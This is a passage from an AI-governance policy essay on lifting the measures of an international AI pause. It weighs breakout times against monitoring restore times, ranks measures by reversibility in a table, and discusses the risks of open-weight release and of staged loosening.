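The snapback was also fast only after someone triggered it. Inspectors confirmed in July 2019 that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, but the Europeans did not act until six years later. The mechanism would have expired on 18 October 2025, three weeks after the sanctions returned.

An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by stating whether a country that has left may still invoke the snapback, and by keeping inspectors appointed and funded while the restrictions are loose, so that sending them back needs no new vote. Some triggers, such as a site staying closed to inspectors for thirty days, could work without any government making an accusation. But the snapback would still depend on powerful states accepting the result.

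### Which measures to remove first

A snapback can restore a rule, but it can't restore everything that the rule protected. A measure is safe to remove early if people could notice a mistake and put the measure back before the danger became serious:

time to notice + time to restore < time to reach a dangerous system.

The time on the right is often called the breakout time. Gan uses a similar condition for two rival countries, in which detecting cheating and responding must take less time than the cheater needs to catch up.

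Suppose rebuilding a monitoring system would take 18 months, and a developer would need six months to build a dangerous AI. If a government dismantled the monitoring and began rebuilding it the next day, the developer could still have the dangerous AI a year before monitoring resumed. The government would probably take longer than a day to notice its mistake, because the people most likely to notice it are the monitors. Monitoring therefore can't be among the first measures to go.

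Lifting the compute limit is different as long as the monitors stay. If they took two months to notice a problem and the government took another month to restore the limit, the developer would have used only three of the six months.

These times can change, so governments would have to recheck them before each step. If AI-run research cut the breakout time to two months, even the compute limit would return too late. But Scher and colleagues suggest that if countries had dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Monitoring could then lapse for a while with much less danger.

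The table applies this reasoning to the main measures. The times are rough judgements.

| Measure | Time needed to restore it | When it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on narrow AI, such as medical systems | Weeks | First, if tests show that the systems are harmless |
| Compute limit, below the level thought dangerous | Weeks, though new models remain | Early, one step at a time |
| Duty to report training runs and incidents | Months | Later, since it costs little and helps people notice mistakes |
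| Ban on training superintelligence | Never, once somebody has trained one | Only on very strong evidence, with inspectors still in place |
| Trained inspectors and chip tracking | Years | After the last dangerous step |
| Bans on publishing the most capable models and the methods for training them | Never, for anything already published | Last, if at all |

Chip tracking takes so long to restore partly because the monitoring technology is slow to develop and install. Under MIRI's draft, countries would have 120 days to gather their large chip clusters into declared sites. But Scher and colleagues expect that secure devices for monitoring chips remotely would take two to five years to develop, and that fitting them to existing chips would take another one to two years, even if inspectors already knew where the chips were. If factories stopped fitting these devices after a declaration, every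 new chip would add to the work of restoring tracking.

In Gan's illustrative example, the least monitoring needed to discourage cheating would catch a cheating country in time in only 32% of cases. That is enough to discourage cheating because the country weighs its chance of success against the benefits of cooperating, and governments may be tempted to keep only that much. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is more than four times what either country would be willing to pay for. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the period in which the two countries would keep to the pause from 18.9 months to 31.8, still well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for 2035 to 2040.

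### Why published models come near the end

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. A company that keeps them private can watch how people use the model, block abusive users, improve its safeguards or switch it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses each of these controls over any downloaded copy. If websites stop offering the model, casual misusers face a significant barrier, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere.

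Safeguards built into the weights offer limited protection. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples undid some of its safeguards. It reports better results from removing harmful topics from the training data, which has to happen before the weights are published.

Open weights also have benefits, including private use, independent research and less dependence on a few companies. Governments could preserve many of these by restricting open release of only the most capable models. But a model that seems weak today may become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it. For models already public, Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. That would prevent large improvements, but people could still use the models as they are.

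Lifting a ban on AI research is a much bigger step than it looks. Even if the ban could return within weeks, nobody could take back training methods published while it was lifted.

### Objections to loosening in stages

Each step in relaxing the measures gives more people a reason to oppose reversing it. Before an increase in the compute limit, companies can lose only the profits they hope to make. A year later they may have borrowed $100 billion to build data centres, and hospitals may depend on the new models. If testers then find a fault, the companies and their customers will press the government to interpret the results generously. Licences that lapse automatically would make clear from the start that permission was temporary, and limiting each step to a few developers at first would reduce the losses from a reversal. Neither measure would remove the pressure, which is another reason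 to set the standards in advance.

Gradual loosening could also end the agreement without the members ever taking a decision that looked like an exit. Finke notes that raising the limit far enough would be equivalent to ending the agreement. Six modest increases are enough to raise it a thousandfold. Standards can also slip if testers compare each model only with the one before. If each step raises the risk by a quarter, no single step looks alarming, but after six the risk is almost four times as high. The members should therefore judge every step against a fixed maximum risk, and set in advance the level of compute or capability beyond which an increase counts as ending the agreement.

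MIRI's objection to developing AI in small steps also applies to loosening restrictions in stages. One of the steps may lead to systems whose failures people could not recover from, and that step could not be reversed. Good results from the earlier steps would not be enough to justify it. Whoever permits it would need evidence as strong as they would need to declare the acute period over all at once.
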